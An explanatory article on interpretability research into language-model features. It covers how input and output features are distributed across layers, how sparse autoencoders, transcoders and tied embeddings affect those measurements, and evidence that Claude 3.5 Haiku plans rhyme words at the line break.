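# Exceptions to the input-to-output depth pattern in language model features, including mid-layer planning features

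## Input features, output features and the usual pattern across layers

The input-to-output depth pattern describes how features tend to change across the successive layers of a large language model. Features are internal units that often stand for one recognisable thing, and interpretability researchers (who study how neural networks compute their outputs) can isolate them within those layers. An early-layer feature is usually best described by the text that activates it, such as a particular word, and a late-layer feature by the next word it makes more likely. Features in between tend to be more abstract. There are exceptions: a few middle-layer features look like late-layer ones, some features have a trigger and an effect that are equally clear, and others near the top are still easiest to understand from the surrounding text. These exceptions matter in practice because the largest collections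 hold millions of features to label, and it is tempting to use a feature's layer to decide what kind of label it needs.

### Layers and token positions

A model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, and produces new text one token at a time. At each token position it maintains a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, describes this vector as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than the identity of the current token. By the last layer, it encodes the model's prediction, which a fixed matrix called the unembedding converts directly into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come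 next.

Each layer has two main parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between token positions, always from earlier to later ones. The MLP processes information within a single position. Every layer processes every position, so each step in the computation has both a layer and a position.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model has a separate residual stream at each token. It produces the answer from the stream at "is" after the final layer, so anything it computes about Dallas at the earlier position has to reach "is" through attention.

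### Where features come from

A model's individual neurons are poor units of analysis because most respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a second, simpler network, often called a dictionary, on the model's activity.

The most common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It converts the model's activations at one place into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds the original activations from the nonzero ones. Each entry in the list is a feature. It has an encoder vector, which determines when the feature activates, and a decoder vector, which determines what it adds to the rebuilt activations. A transcoder has a similar form, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from that MLP's input,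 so its features stand in for a step of computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

This design makes a feature's depth harder to define. An SAE feature belongs to one place in the model, whereas a CLT feature reads from one layer and writes to many. Researchers list a CLT feature under the layer it reads from, so much of a "middle-layer" feature's effect on the logits may come from what it writes to layers near the output.

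Researchers can use a CLT to build an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others and the output on one prompt. The graph describes a stand-in for the model with the attention patterns fixed at their original values, so it shows what information attention moved but not why the model attended to those positions. Researchers check a graph by setting a feature in the real model to zero (ablation) or forcing it up or down (steering), then seeing whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

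### Two ends of a feature

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes each feature as having an encoder side, which reads from the residual stream, and a decoder side, which writes to it. Either side can be interpretable without the other. An input feature is best described on the encoder side, by the text that activates it, and an output feature on the decoder side, by the tokens it makes more or less likely. Ameisen and colleagues call features that promote a token "say X" features, so a "say Austin" feature makes "Austin" more likely as the next token.

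Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give an example of each from Gemma-2, Google's family of open models. The input feature, in layer 8, activates on the word "primary". The output feature, in layer 22, promotes "hair" and its variants but activates on other tokens. When they strengthened the "hair" feature by a suitable amount and had the model continue "She saw a", it wrote a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Strengthening the "primary" feature moderately had no visible effect on meaning. At high strength, the model repeatedly wrote "school", as though the previous word had been "primary".

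The "primary" feature is also easy to misinterpret from its top tokens. Steering with it produced mostly "school", although multiplying its decoder vector by the unembedding gives top tokens that are all forms of "primary", which alone would suggest a "say primary" feature. The top tokens reflect only the feature's direct effect, which is its influence on the logits through the unembedding alone. The feature also has an indirect effect through later features and attention. Here, the later layers apparently used the feature as information about the current word to predict what tends to follow it.

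Every feature is activated by something and affects later computation. An input feature is one that can be described more briefly and accurately by what activates it than by its effects.

### The depth gradient

Lindsey and colleagues observe that, on most prompts, paths through an attribution graph begin with input features, which represent tokens or other low-level properties of the text, and end with output features. Features for higher-level concepts or computations typically lie between them. Ameisen and colleagues likewise report that input features are common in early layers and output features in late ones. They found these two kinds easiest to label, while the abstract features common in middle layers took more work.

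The Dallas prompt follows this order fairly well. Features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas, features for "capital" activate "say a capital" features, and the Texas and "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin". The Texas step occurs in the real model as well as in the diagram, since Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento" when Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features.

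An older idea, detokenization and retokenization, underlies the gradient. Tokens are an awkward format for meaning because the vocabulary cuts many words into arbitrary pieces. On this view, the early layers assemble the pieces into words and phrases (detokenization), the middle layers work with what the words mean, and the late layers convert the result back into pieces that the model can output one at a time (retokenization). Lindsey and colleagues found an example of detokenization in a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit". The word "contraire" spans several tokens in that prompt, and together they activate abstract features that the model also uses in other languages.

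The same team ran an experiment that supports this pattern without relying on labels. They took translations of the same paragraphs, recorded which features activated anywhere in each version, and divided the number of features common to two versions by the number active in either. They used unrelated paragraphs in the same pair of languages as a baseline. Features near the beginning and end of the model were highly specific to one language, while features in the middle were shared much more. This shows that features at both ends of the model are closely tied to particular words, but it doesn't distinguish the input end from the output end.

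Other papers divide the layers in similar ways. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) proposes four stages of inference: detokenization, feature engineering, prediction ensembling and "residual sharpening". *From Input to Output* (2026) reports that SAE features at layer 0 often capture word fragments, capitals and punctuation, that layer 6 features often capture associations between words, and that layer 12 is a transition where effects on output tokens remain indirect. *Verbalizable Representations* divides the layers of Claude models into a sensory band, a long "workspace" band and a short motor band, where internal representations turn into the next token. Its instrument finds almost nothing legible in the first third of the layers, and the paper leaves open whether such content is missing there or the instrument fails to read it.

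Lindsey and colleagues offer the gradient from input to output features as a broad observation from many graphs of one model, and their method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Feature counts in other models mostly show the same order, with qualifications. In Gemma-2, for example, Arad and colleagues found that middle-layer features score low on both their input and their output measure, and Liu and Deng's measure gives a U-shape across depth, which they link to tied embeddings (the use of one matrix both to read in tokens and to score output tokens).

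### Why one should expect it

The architecture partly explains this pattern. Features in the earliest layers have little to respond to except tokens. Attention in the first layers can bring in neighbouring tokens, so features for simple combinations can appear quite early. Ameisen and colleagues found a layer-1 feature that responded to the pair "Michael Jordan". A feature that depends on an intermediate result can only be computed after that result.

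Their work on addition includes an argument for why some abstractions need more than one step. Suppose a single feature takes the two digits directly as input and must activate whenever they add up to 5. Before its threshold applies, the feature's input is the sum of a contribution from the first digit and one from the second. The inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 therefore have the same total as the inputs for 1+3 and 2+4, because both pairs contain the same digits in the same positions. If the feature activates on both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also activate on at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, neither of which makes 5. A feature that activates exactly when the sum is 5 must therefore use features from an earlier layer that have already combined the digits.

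A feature in the last layer can affect the text only by changing the logits for the next token. The layer's output goes only to the unembedding, and attention at later positions cannot access it, because attention in any layer draws only on what lower layers have written. A feature one layer down can also act through the last layer, and the number of possible routes grows with each layer further down.

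So the architecture limits what early features can respond to and what late features can do. An early feature may still have a simple effect on the output. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, found first-layer features for the "=" sign that directly promote simple numbers. A late feature may still respond to something as subtle as the model can represent. For the middle layers, the argument doesn't determine what features respond to or what they do. The gradient there depends on what training produces, so exceptions are not surprising.

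### What counts as an exception

A feature counts as an exception if the description that fits it best is one the usual pattern would place at a different depth, or if it has a clear trigger and a clear effect in layers where most features have neither. The kinds of exception below differ in where the feature sits and in whether its trigger, its effect or both are clear. All the examples come from the graphs of Lindsey and colleagues.

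| Kind of exception | What the gradient suggests instead | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Output-like, but at middle depth | Features that promote particular words sit near the top | "Say a capital", which acts partly through later "say Austin" features; "rabbit", active a whole line before the word is due |
| Clear at both ends, in middle layers | Middle-layer features are abstract and hard to tie to tokens | Antonym features, active just before the model gives an opposite; a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 |
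| Late, but best described by context | Late features make sense through the tokens they promote | A feature active where "Austin" is the likely next token, which lowers the score of "Austin" |

The boundaries are not sharp. Lindsey and colleagues define output features by the tokens they promote or suppress, so the feature that suppresses "Austin" could be classed as an ordinary output feature. But a label based only on its tokens, such as "avoid Austin", would leave out the fact that the feature activates exactly where "Austin" is about to appear. The researchers suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence but are uncertain of their exact role.

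Some apparent exceptions may also be artifacts of the tools. A CLT lists a feature at the layer it reads from, even if it writes mostly to later layers, and a list of promoted tokens can make an input feature look like an output feature, as with "primary". A convincing exception needs evidence from interventions as well as a suggestive label.

### Early in depth and early in the text

"Early" can refer to depth in the network or position in the text, and discussions of planning often conflate the two. *Verbalizable Representations* calls them the transformer's two time dimensions. Every later layer at the same position can use what a layer writes, and attention makes it available to later positions as well. In the Dallas prompt, a first-layer feature at "is" is early in depth but late in the text. A last-layer feature at "capital" is early in the text but can affect only the prediction of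 the next token, "of".

A feature's layer and token position do constrain each other in one respect. A feature can influence a word several tokens later only if at least one layer above it carries the signal to the later position. A planned-word feature, such as the "rabbit" feature active at the line break before a line of verse ending in that word, therefore cannot be in the last layer. Its position in the text does not determine how far below the last layer it is.

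Attribution graphs make it easy to confuse a feature's position in the text with its depth in the model. Lindsey and colleagues note that their pruned graphs often show features at all layers on the final token but only lower-layer features on the tokens before it. The model has late-layer features at those earlier tokens too, but pruning removes them because they mostly affect the predictions made there and contribute little to the word under study. On such a graph, a planned-word feature tends to appear early in both the text and the layers, but only its layer is evidence against the usual depth pattern. A planned-word feature just below the last layer would fit that pattern, even if it appeared early in the text.

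## How the pattern depends on the measure and the model

Whether a feature counts as an exception depends on which of its sides, input or output, is judged to be clear. Some researchers multiply the feature's vectors by the model's token matrices and check whether the highest-ranked tokens form a recognisable group. Others run the model and compare the tokens that activate the feature with the tokens it promotes. In Gemma-2, many early-layer features have a clear output side according to the matrix method, but almost none do when the model is run. Most of this disagreement seems to come from a design choice in Gemma-2 that makes a feature for the current word look like a feature for the next one.

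### Reading a feature from its weights

Liu and Deng work from the weights alone, without any text. For the input end, they compare a feature's encoder vector, w_enc, with the embedding of every token. The embedding e_t is the vector that the model puts into the residual stream when it reads token t. For the output end, they compare the decoder vector, w_dec, with the token's vector in the unembedding, u_t. Each comparison is a dot product, which is large when two vectors point in the same direction:

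input reading of token t = w_enc · e_t

output reading of token t = FinalNorm(w_dec) · u_t

FinalNorm rescales the residual stream just before the unembedding. Tokens with a high input reading tend to activate the feature, and the active feature raises the logits of tokens with a high output reading.

Suppose a model's vocabulary is "cat", "dog", "purr" and "bark", and its residual stream has eight numbers. The tokens' embeddings have a 1 in places one to four, respectively, and their unembedding vectors have a 1 in places five to eight, with zeros everywhere else. A feature has the encoder vector (0.9, 0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the decoder vector (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.8, 0.1). Its input reading is 0.9 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". Leaving out the rescaling, its output reading is 0.8 for "purr" and 0.1 for "bark". So the feature activates mainly on "cat" and promotes "purr".

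If the feature's decoder vector is instead identical to its encoder vector, the feature only records that the current token is "cat". Its input reading stays the same, but its output reading is zero for every token because the unembedding does not use the places where the feature writes. A later layer could still use the record to predict "purr".

### Deciding which readings are clear

A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, so Liu and Deng need a rule for when a list of scores is clear. They require that a feature's top ten tokens have similar spellings and embeddings that point in similar directions, and that the scores of its top 100 tokens be concentrated on a few of them (low entropy). To measure spelling similarity, they count the single-character edits needed to turn one token into another, divide by the length of the longer token, and subtract the result from 1. This gives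 0.8 for "http" and "https" and 0 for "Paris" and "Rome".

None of the three measures has a natural cutoff, so the researchers set each cutoff at the measure's median in one layer and applied it to all the others. For the output reading, they chose a layer about two-thirds of the way up (layer 16 in Gemma-2-2B, 27 in Gemma-2-9B and 20 in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta). For the input reading, they chose layers 3, 6 and 3, respectively. The resulting cutoffs differ between models. Gemma-2-9B features pass the output reading with an embedding similarity above 0.33 and an entropy below 0.55, while Llama-3.1-8B features pass with a similarity above 0.09 and an entropy below 2.91. Pass rates can therefore be compared between layers of the same model, but differences in their levels between models mean little.

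Even within a model, the shape of the curve is more reliable than its height. Moving all the cutoffs from the 25th percentile to the 75th lowered the average output pass rate in Gemma-2-9B from 50.5% to 10.0%, but the ranking of layers hardly changed. The rank correlation for the output reading was at least 0.95 in all three models. The input reading is less stable, with a correlation as low as 0.72 in Gemma-2-2B. Very small differences in entropy also determine which features pass its entropy test, because the cutoffs lie between 4.598 and 4.605 and the highest possible entropy for 100 tokens is about 4.605.

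To check the rule, Liu and Deng asked another model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, whether each feature's top five tokens had one coherent meaning. For each model and reading, they used 1,000 features that passed all three tests and 1,000 that failed all three in each of eight layers. Agreement between the rule and Llama's answers, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.80 to 0.87. This supports the rule on clear cases, but it leaves out features that passed one or two tests. Llama also saw only the tokens, so its answers show whether the list is coherent, not what the feature does in the model.

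The rule probably undercounts features like "say a capital", which matter for exceptions. Such a feature promotes many differently spelled names, so it may fail the spelling and entropy tests even though a person could easily label it. In Gemma-2-9B, the judge found a coherent meaning in about 14% of the output lists that had failed all three tests.

### Tied and untied embeddings

The results split the three models into two groups.

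| Model | Embeddings | Average output pass rate | Average input pass rate | Shape across depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Tied | 24.0% | 24.7% | Both readings form a U |
| Gemma-2-9B | Tied | 25.6% | 25.2% | Both readings form a U |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Untied | 20.8% | 8.9% | Output rises, input falls |

In both Gemma-2 models, the number of features with a clear output reading is high in the first layers, falls in the middle, and rises again towards the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, the output pass rate starts near zero and climbs to just over 50% at the last layer. The input pass rate starts very high and becomes negligible after the first third of the model. The two curves cross near layer 11, where both are below 1%.

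Models with tied embeddings use the same matrix for input and output, so e_t and u_t are the same vector. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-2 and Gemma among the models with tied embeddings, and Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 among those without. Within the Qwen3 family, models of up to 4 billion parameters have tied embeddings, while larger ones have separate matrices.

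Separate embedding and unembedding matrices end up very different. Lopardo and colleagues compared each token's two vectors in an untied version of OLMo-1B, an open research model, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.012, close to that of unrelated directions. *Representational Capacity* (2026) also reports that the two vectors are largely orthogonal in several untied models. An early Llama-3.1 feature that records the current token is therefore unlikely to align with the unembedding, and its output list looks like noise.

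Tying removes that separation. In the earliest layers of a tied model, the residual stream that an SAE has to reconstruct is still close to the current token's embedding. A "cat" feature therefore needs a decoder vector close to the embedding of "cat", which the model also uses to score "cat" as the next token. A tied version of the toy model needs only four numbers in its stream, because each token has a single vector.

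| Toy feature | Input reading (cat, dog, purr, bark) | Output reading (cat, dog, purr, bark) |
|---|---|---|
| "Say purr", untied | 0.9, 0.3, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0.8, 0.1 |
| Record of "cat", untied | 0.9, 0.3, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Record of "cat", tied | 0.9, 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.3, 0, 0 |

On its output list alone, the last feature looks like a "say cat" feature. All it has done is echo its input.

A tied model can't rely on such echoes for its predictions. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of an attention head in GPT-2 Small, cites an earlier result that a tied model with no layers cannot perfectly model which token follows which. The dot product is symmetric, so the score for "York" after "New" would equal the score for "New" after "York". The layers therefore have to transform the current token's vector, and much of that transformation happens after the first few layers.

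Lopardo and colleagues found direct evidence that a readable early state need not be close to the model's prediction. They trained a separate linear translation from each layer of OLMo-1B to its final output and measured how much the translated predictions still differed from the model's. At the input layer, the gap was about 9.2 bits in the tied version, which uses the same matrix for input and output, and 7.0 bits in the untied version. The tied model's early states were therefore further from its final prediction, despite the shared matrix. The researchers attribute this to the output side dominating early training, which makes the shared matrix mostly an output matrix and leaves the first layers with embeddings suited to output rather than input.

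The two readings can differ somewhat even in Gemma-2, because an SAE feature's encoder and decoder need not match. Liu and Deng found an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 between encoder and decoder in Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. The similarity was much lower throughout Llama-3.1-8B.

The falling input curve in Llama-3.1-8B may also exaggerate how quickly features stop responding to particular tokens. The input reading compares the encoder with the raw embedding, which is what the model starts with but not necessarily what later layers use. *Copy Suppression* reports that circuits in GPT-2 Small that use the current token's identity often depend more on the output of the first MLP than on the embedding. If Llama-3.1 also re-encodes its tokens, a layer-11 feature could respond to exactly one word and still fail the input test.

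### What ablation settles

Liu and Deng tested the output reading by ablation. In eight layers of Gemma-2-9B and eight of Llama-3.1-8B, they sampled 100 features that pass all three tests. For each feature, they took the text that activates it most strongly, cut the text off at the token where the activation peaks, and measured how far ablating the feature moved the logit of its top token. They then ablated a comparison feature from the same layer that was active at the same position, had a decoder vector of nearly the same length and failed all three tests.

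The feature with the clear output reading had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median effect for these features ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 logits, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features.

The ablation result is weaker evidence that the early Gemma-2 features are output features. Ablation subtracts the feature's decoder vector from the residual stream. If that vector lines up with "cat", subtracting it should change the logit of "cat" unless later layers cancel the difference, even if the feature merely echoes "cat". The published figures also give only the size of each change, so they don't show whether ablation made the token less likely, as it should for a "say X" feature.

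The early changes are also small in practice. At layer 5 of Gemma-2-9B, the median change was 1.36 logits. With the other logits fixed, that alters a token's odds by a factor of about four, so a token with a one-in-100,000 chance of coming next would still be very unlikely. At layer 40, the median change was 7.13 logits, which alters the odds more than a thousandfold.

Liu and Deng also measured how much removing a feature changed the whole next-token distribution, using KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. The median was 0.036 at layer 5 and 0.016 at layer 10, compared with 0.38 at layer 40. So removing an early feature barely changed the model's next-token prediction, even on the text that activated the feature most. A feature that echoes the current token would have this small effect, since a text rarely repeats the word it has just used.

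Ablation cannot test the input reading, as the researchers acknowledge, because setting a feature to zero removes what it writes but does not show what activates it. They rely on the judge for the input reading instead. Their Llama-3.1 ablations also start at layer 16, above nearly all the features with a clear input reading.

### Effects on attention

A feature can affect later computation without aligning with any token. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can attend to, and draws most information from the positions that match best. Liu and Deng multiplied each feature's decoder vector by the next layer's query and key matrices to estimate how the feature would alter these comparisons.

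In Gemma-2, the total scores are negative in early and late layers and strongly positive in the middle, roughly the reverse of the U-shape in the token readings. In Llama-3.1-8B, they are negative in almost every layer but largest in magnitude in the middle. The researchers conclude that middle-layer features take part most in the next layer's attention. In most Gemma-2 layers, features that fail the token tests have higher attention scores than those that pass. In Llama-3.1's early layers, however, features that recognise input tokens can have the higher scores.

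Ablation strongly supports the claim that individual features steer attention. "Query specialists" are features whose ten best-matching keys would receive more than 95% of the attention in at least one head. About 54% of features in Gemma-2-9B qualify, and about 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating a specialist changed the attention pattern far more than ablating a comparison feature. The median ratio between the two effects ranged from 43 to 2,161, depending on the layer.

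The peak in the middle layers is less certain. Attention depends only on the differences between the scores of competing keys, so adding the same amount to every key has no effect. Liu and Deng use this to explain why negative totals in Llama-3.1 are harmless. But their totals average each feature's score over all keys, and that average is the part that has no effect on attention. In the ablation test on Gemma-2-9B, the median KL divergence was highest at layer 5, at 0.25, and stayed between 0.01 and 0.06 from layer 10 upwards. The claim that features at every depth can steer attention is therefore safer than the claim that middle-layer features do so most. Either way, a middle-layer feature with an unreadable token list may still have a specific function.

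### Comparing triggers with effects

Arad and colleagues take the top 20 tokens from the same kind of output list and use the model's behaviour to test whether they describe the feature's input or its output. Their input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that also appear on the list, measured over 20 to 100 sentences per feature. The "primary" feature scores 0.82 because its list includes the word that activates it, while the "hair" feature scores 0.

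For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and turn the feature up sharply. They then look at whichever listed token ranks highest in the model's prediction:

P = (1 − r / |V|) × p

output score = P with steering − P without steering

Here r is the token's rank, p is its probability and |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is so large that the factor in brackets is close to 1 for any token with a realistic chance of appearing, so the score is roughly the token's gain in probability. "Hair" scores 0.81 and "primary" scores 0.000005.

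Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For Gemma-2-9B, both papers used public Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 features per layer. In the first half of the layers, input scores tend to be high and output scores close to zero, and in the last third the order reverses. This explains most of the left side of the U-shape. The early layers' word lists are coherent, but they describe what the features respond to, and turning the features up doesn't make the model write the listed words.

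Arad and colleagues give examples of readable output lists from layers 0 and 1, in response to other researchers who had found early-layer lists hard to interpret. One layer-0 feature activates on the "in" of "elastin" and "fibrillin", and its list includes "inning" and "IN". These lists are probably readable because Gemma-2 ties its input and output embeddings. In Llama-3.1, which does not, an equally good detector of "in" could have a meaningless output list and therefore an input score of zero. Arad and colleagues tested only Gemma-2 and call for work on other models.

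The low scores in the middle layers are also easy to misread, because both scores depend on the output list, which captures only direct effects. A feature could respond to one clear theme, promote a different set of words through later layers, and score zero on both. Some of the apparent gap between early input features and late output features may come from this reliance.

*From Input to Output* shows that the depth pattern can depend heavily on the method. It scored 250 Gemma Scope features in five layers before and after several rounds of refinement by an automated agent. The initial output score rose from 23% at layer 0 to 47% at layer 24, with a small dip at layer 12. After refinement, the score varied only between 66% and 72% across the layers.

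### High scores at both ends

Most features that Arad and colleagues sampled score high on either input or output and near zero on the other. They say "a few" features score high on both, but don't give a percentage. Their examples of these features in Gemma-2-2B are spread across layers 3, 13, 17, 18 and 20.

Some of these features behave differently from what their scores suggest. A layer-18 feature with an input score of 0.87 and an output score of 0.22 activates on "contact" and has "contact" at the top of its token list, but amplifying it made the model repeat "lenses". Amplifying a layer-20 feature for "mission" likewise produced "statement". The output score counts these as successes because "lenses" and "statement" appear further down the features' token lists. The "primary" feature behaves much like this, with "school" as the word that usually follows.

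The team checked whether this was common by measuring how much more often than chance the generated word and the top listed word occur together in ordinary web text. The association was stronger for features with input scores of at least 0.1, whatever their output score. It was negative on average for features with a high output score and a low input score. This fits features that make the model write their top listed word directly, since words rarely follow themselves. The comparison covers only 100 to 200 word pairs per model, but it suggests that a feature with high input and output scores is often an input feature whose usual next word happens to be on its list.

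### Output scores and steering

If the output score correctly identifies output features, those features should work better for steering. Arad and colleagues steered the models on 50 short prompts and counted how many listed tokens appeared in each continuation. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 with no selection and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with output scores above 0.9. Choosing features only by depth, from roughly the upper 40% of the layers, gave about 0.8. Selecting by depth helped, but scoring each feature individually helped more. The output score and this measure of success both count tokens from the same list, so some improvement was almost guaranteed.

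A test on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, avoids that problem. Another language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for whether it contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. The test used SAE features from layers 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the combined rating from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20, and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31.

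The paper's headline claim of a two- to threefold improvement uses the lower SAE ratings reported in AxBench, 0.19 and 0.14, as its baseline. Compared with the paper's own unfiltered run, the improvements are about 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold. Filtering also drops the concepts whose features fail the threshold, so the comparison with methods tested on every concept is not quite fair. Prompting alone scored about 1.07 at both layers.

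The larger gain came at layer 20, halfway through a 42-layer model. Features there are more mixed in quality, so a filter has more poor candidates to remove. This mix also means that some features at that depth steer well, although the typical middle-layer feature scores close to zero.

### What "layer" means for each kind of dictionary

The SAEs in both papers reconstruct the residual stream at one layer. The stream at that point includes whatever earlier layers wrote that has not since been removed, so a feature in a layer-20 SAE may represent something that layer 3 computed. A feature's layer is only the latest point at which the model could have produced the information, so some late features that look like input features may be left over from early layers.

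The layer of a transcoder feature is easier to interpret than that of a sparse autoencoder feature, because transcoders approximate an MLP's computation instead of reconstructing activations (*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, 2024). A layer-20 transcoder feature therefore describes a step of computation at a known depth, although it doesn't cover anything that attention writes.

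For a CLT feature, which writes to many layers, Ameisen and colleagues define the operation in two steps:

activations at layer ℓ = JumpReLU(encoder at ℓ × residual stream at ℓ)

predicted MLP output at layer ℓ = sum over all layers k ≤ ℓ of (decoder from k to ℓ × activations at k)

In a model with layers numbered 1 to 30, a feature that reads at layer 10 has 21 decoder vectors, one for each layer it writes to (layers 10 through 30). An edge in an attribution graph combines the effects of all the decoder vectors that can reach its target, so an edge from this feature to the logits doesn't show whether the feature promotes a word by writing to layer 10 or to layer 30.

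This also complicates interventions. Ameisen and colleagues change what a feature writes across a chosen range of layers and let the model run normally above it, and the choice of range can affect the result. In one of their examples, an 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the "Analytics" features act mostly through "say DAG" and related features from layer 13 upwards. If the range also covers those later features, the intervention can't change their activations, so the team expected the measured effect to shrink as the range extended towards the output.

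CLTs may also change the apparent order of a computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a test on a toy model of Boolean logic whose workings the researchers knew. The CLTs could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that matched the model's behaviour. If the same happened in a language model, a middle-layer feature might appear to promote a word directly when the real model needed an intermediate step. The final output would match in both cases, so researchers would have to intervene on the suspected intermediate step in the original model to detect the difference.

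## Planned rhyme words in Claude 3.5 Haiku

When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible endings of the second line sometimes activate before the model starts writing that line. Lindsey and colleagues closely studied one of these, a "rabbit" feature that activates at the line break. It seems to break the depth gradient because it leads the model to write a particular word, as output features near the top do, but it acts through other features in higher layers. Interventions show that it influences how the line ends. It is less clear whether that makes it an output feature, and exactly which layer it is in.

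### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The prompt is a request for a rhyming couplet with the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" when it chose the most likely token at each step. The last word has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense.

The researchers expected the model to improvise. Some features at the end of the line would promote words with the right sound, others would promote words with the right meaning, and the model would write "rabbit" because both groups promoted it. In Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), they write that they set out to show the model didn't plan ahead.

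The attribution graph for "rabbit" instead ran through the newline token between the two lines:

1. Features active on "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et".
2. The rhyme features activate features for candidate words, including "rabbit" and "habit", on the newline.
3. The candidate features activate "say rabbit" features at the last position before the rhyme.
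4. The "say rabbit" features raise the logit of "rabbit".

The full graph also contains features for earlier sounds in the rhyme, including a group for words that contain the "ab" of "grab". These may explain why the candidates match "grab it" so well, when many other words end in an "it" sound.

The features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues see this as a sign of planning, because the model represents several possible endings and the balance between them affects what it writes. They doubt that more complex plans could work this way, since a fixed set of features could hardly include one for every plan.

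Models often store information on punctuation and line breaks, which makes a newline a less surprising place for a plan. In another set of Haiku graphs, "harmful request" features often activate on the newlines after a user's message. Lindsey and colleagues also cite earlier research in which the newlines between paragraphs carried information about the topics of later paragraphs.

This graph, like any attribution graph, is only a hypothesis about the real model. Where the CLT fails to reproduce the original model's activity, the graph has an error node, which affects the result but has no interpretation. The graph also cannot explain why the end of the second line draws on the newline, because its attention patterns are fixed. The researchers grouped related features by hand to make the diagram readable, which hides much of the detail.

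The couplet was also selected from the prompts on which the method gave satisfying insight, about a quarter of those tried. Lindsey and colleagues call their published examples existence proofs from a biased sample. Such examples can show that Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme, but not how often. According to Anthropic, understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort, and those circuits capture only a fraction of the model's computation.

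### Changing the plan at the newline

To test the hypothesis in the real model, the researchers suppressed the planned-word and rhyme features at the newline or injected features for other words and rhymes. These changes strongly affected the probability of the final word. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected a "green" feature from another poem, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", but the line no longer rhymed.

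Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's output, here the final word of the couplet, as their most important evidence. Features within the range of layers they alter are guaranteed to respond as the graph's direct connections predict, so those features' agreement with the graph proves little. In the original couplet, six words separate the newline from "rabbit", so an intervention at the newline has to affect the output through later positions.

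They then repeated the intervention at each token position in turn, steering "rabbit" and "habit" down and "green" up. It changed the final word only at the newline. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only there, so there is little to suppress at other positions. But adding "green" after the newline, closer to the end of the line, also had no effect, which suggests that the model retrieves the planned word from the newline specifically.

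### Writing towards the planned word

Haiku's couplet provides evidence of both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, the representation of a future word causes the model to write that word, but need not influence the words before it. Planning is also backward when the representation shapes the words leading up to the planned one.

Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph, this one for "like", the fourth word of the second line. In it, the same "rabbit" features on the newline promoted comparison features, which activate before phrases such as "like a". A comparison is a natural way to get from a man's hunger to a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead.

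Planning ahead can help a model even when it is trained only to predict the next token. In a LessWrong discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a commenter who appears to be one of the researchers gives a smaller example. Asked what to call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". To choose "An" over "A", it has to represent something about the next word before writing it. In the rhyme, word choices depend in the same way on a word further ahead.

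The researchers also repeated their interventions and had the model resample the whole second line, 500 times per experiment. The model restructured the line to lead up to the new ending. With 500 samples, the standard error of an estimated probability is at most about 2.2 percentage points, so sampling noise is a minor concern. A bigger one is that all these samples come from one couplet.

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the effect extended to other poems by injecting the "rabbit" and "green" features on a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. If they tried each feature once in every poem, that is 35 successes out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 81%.

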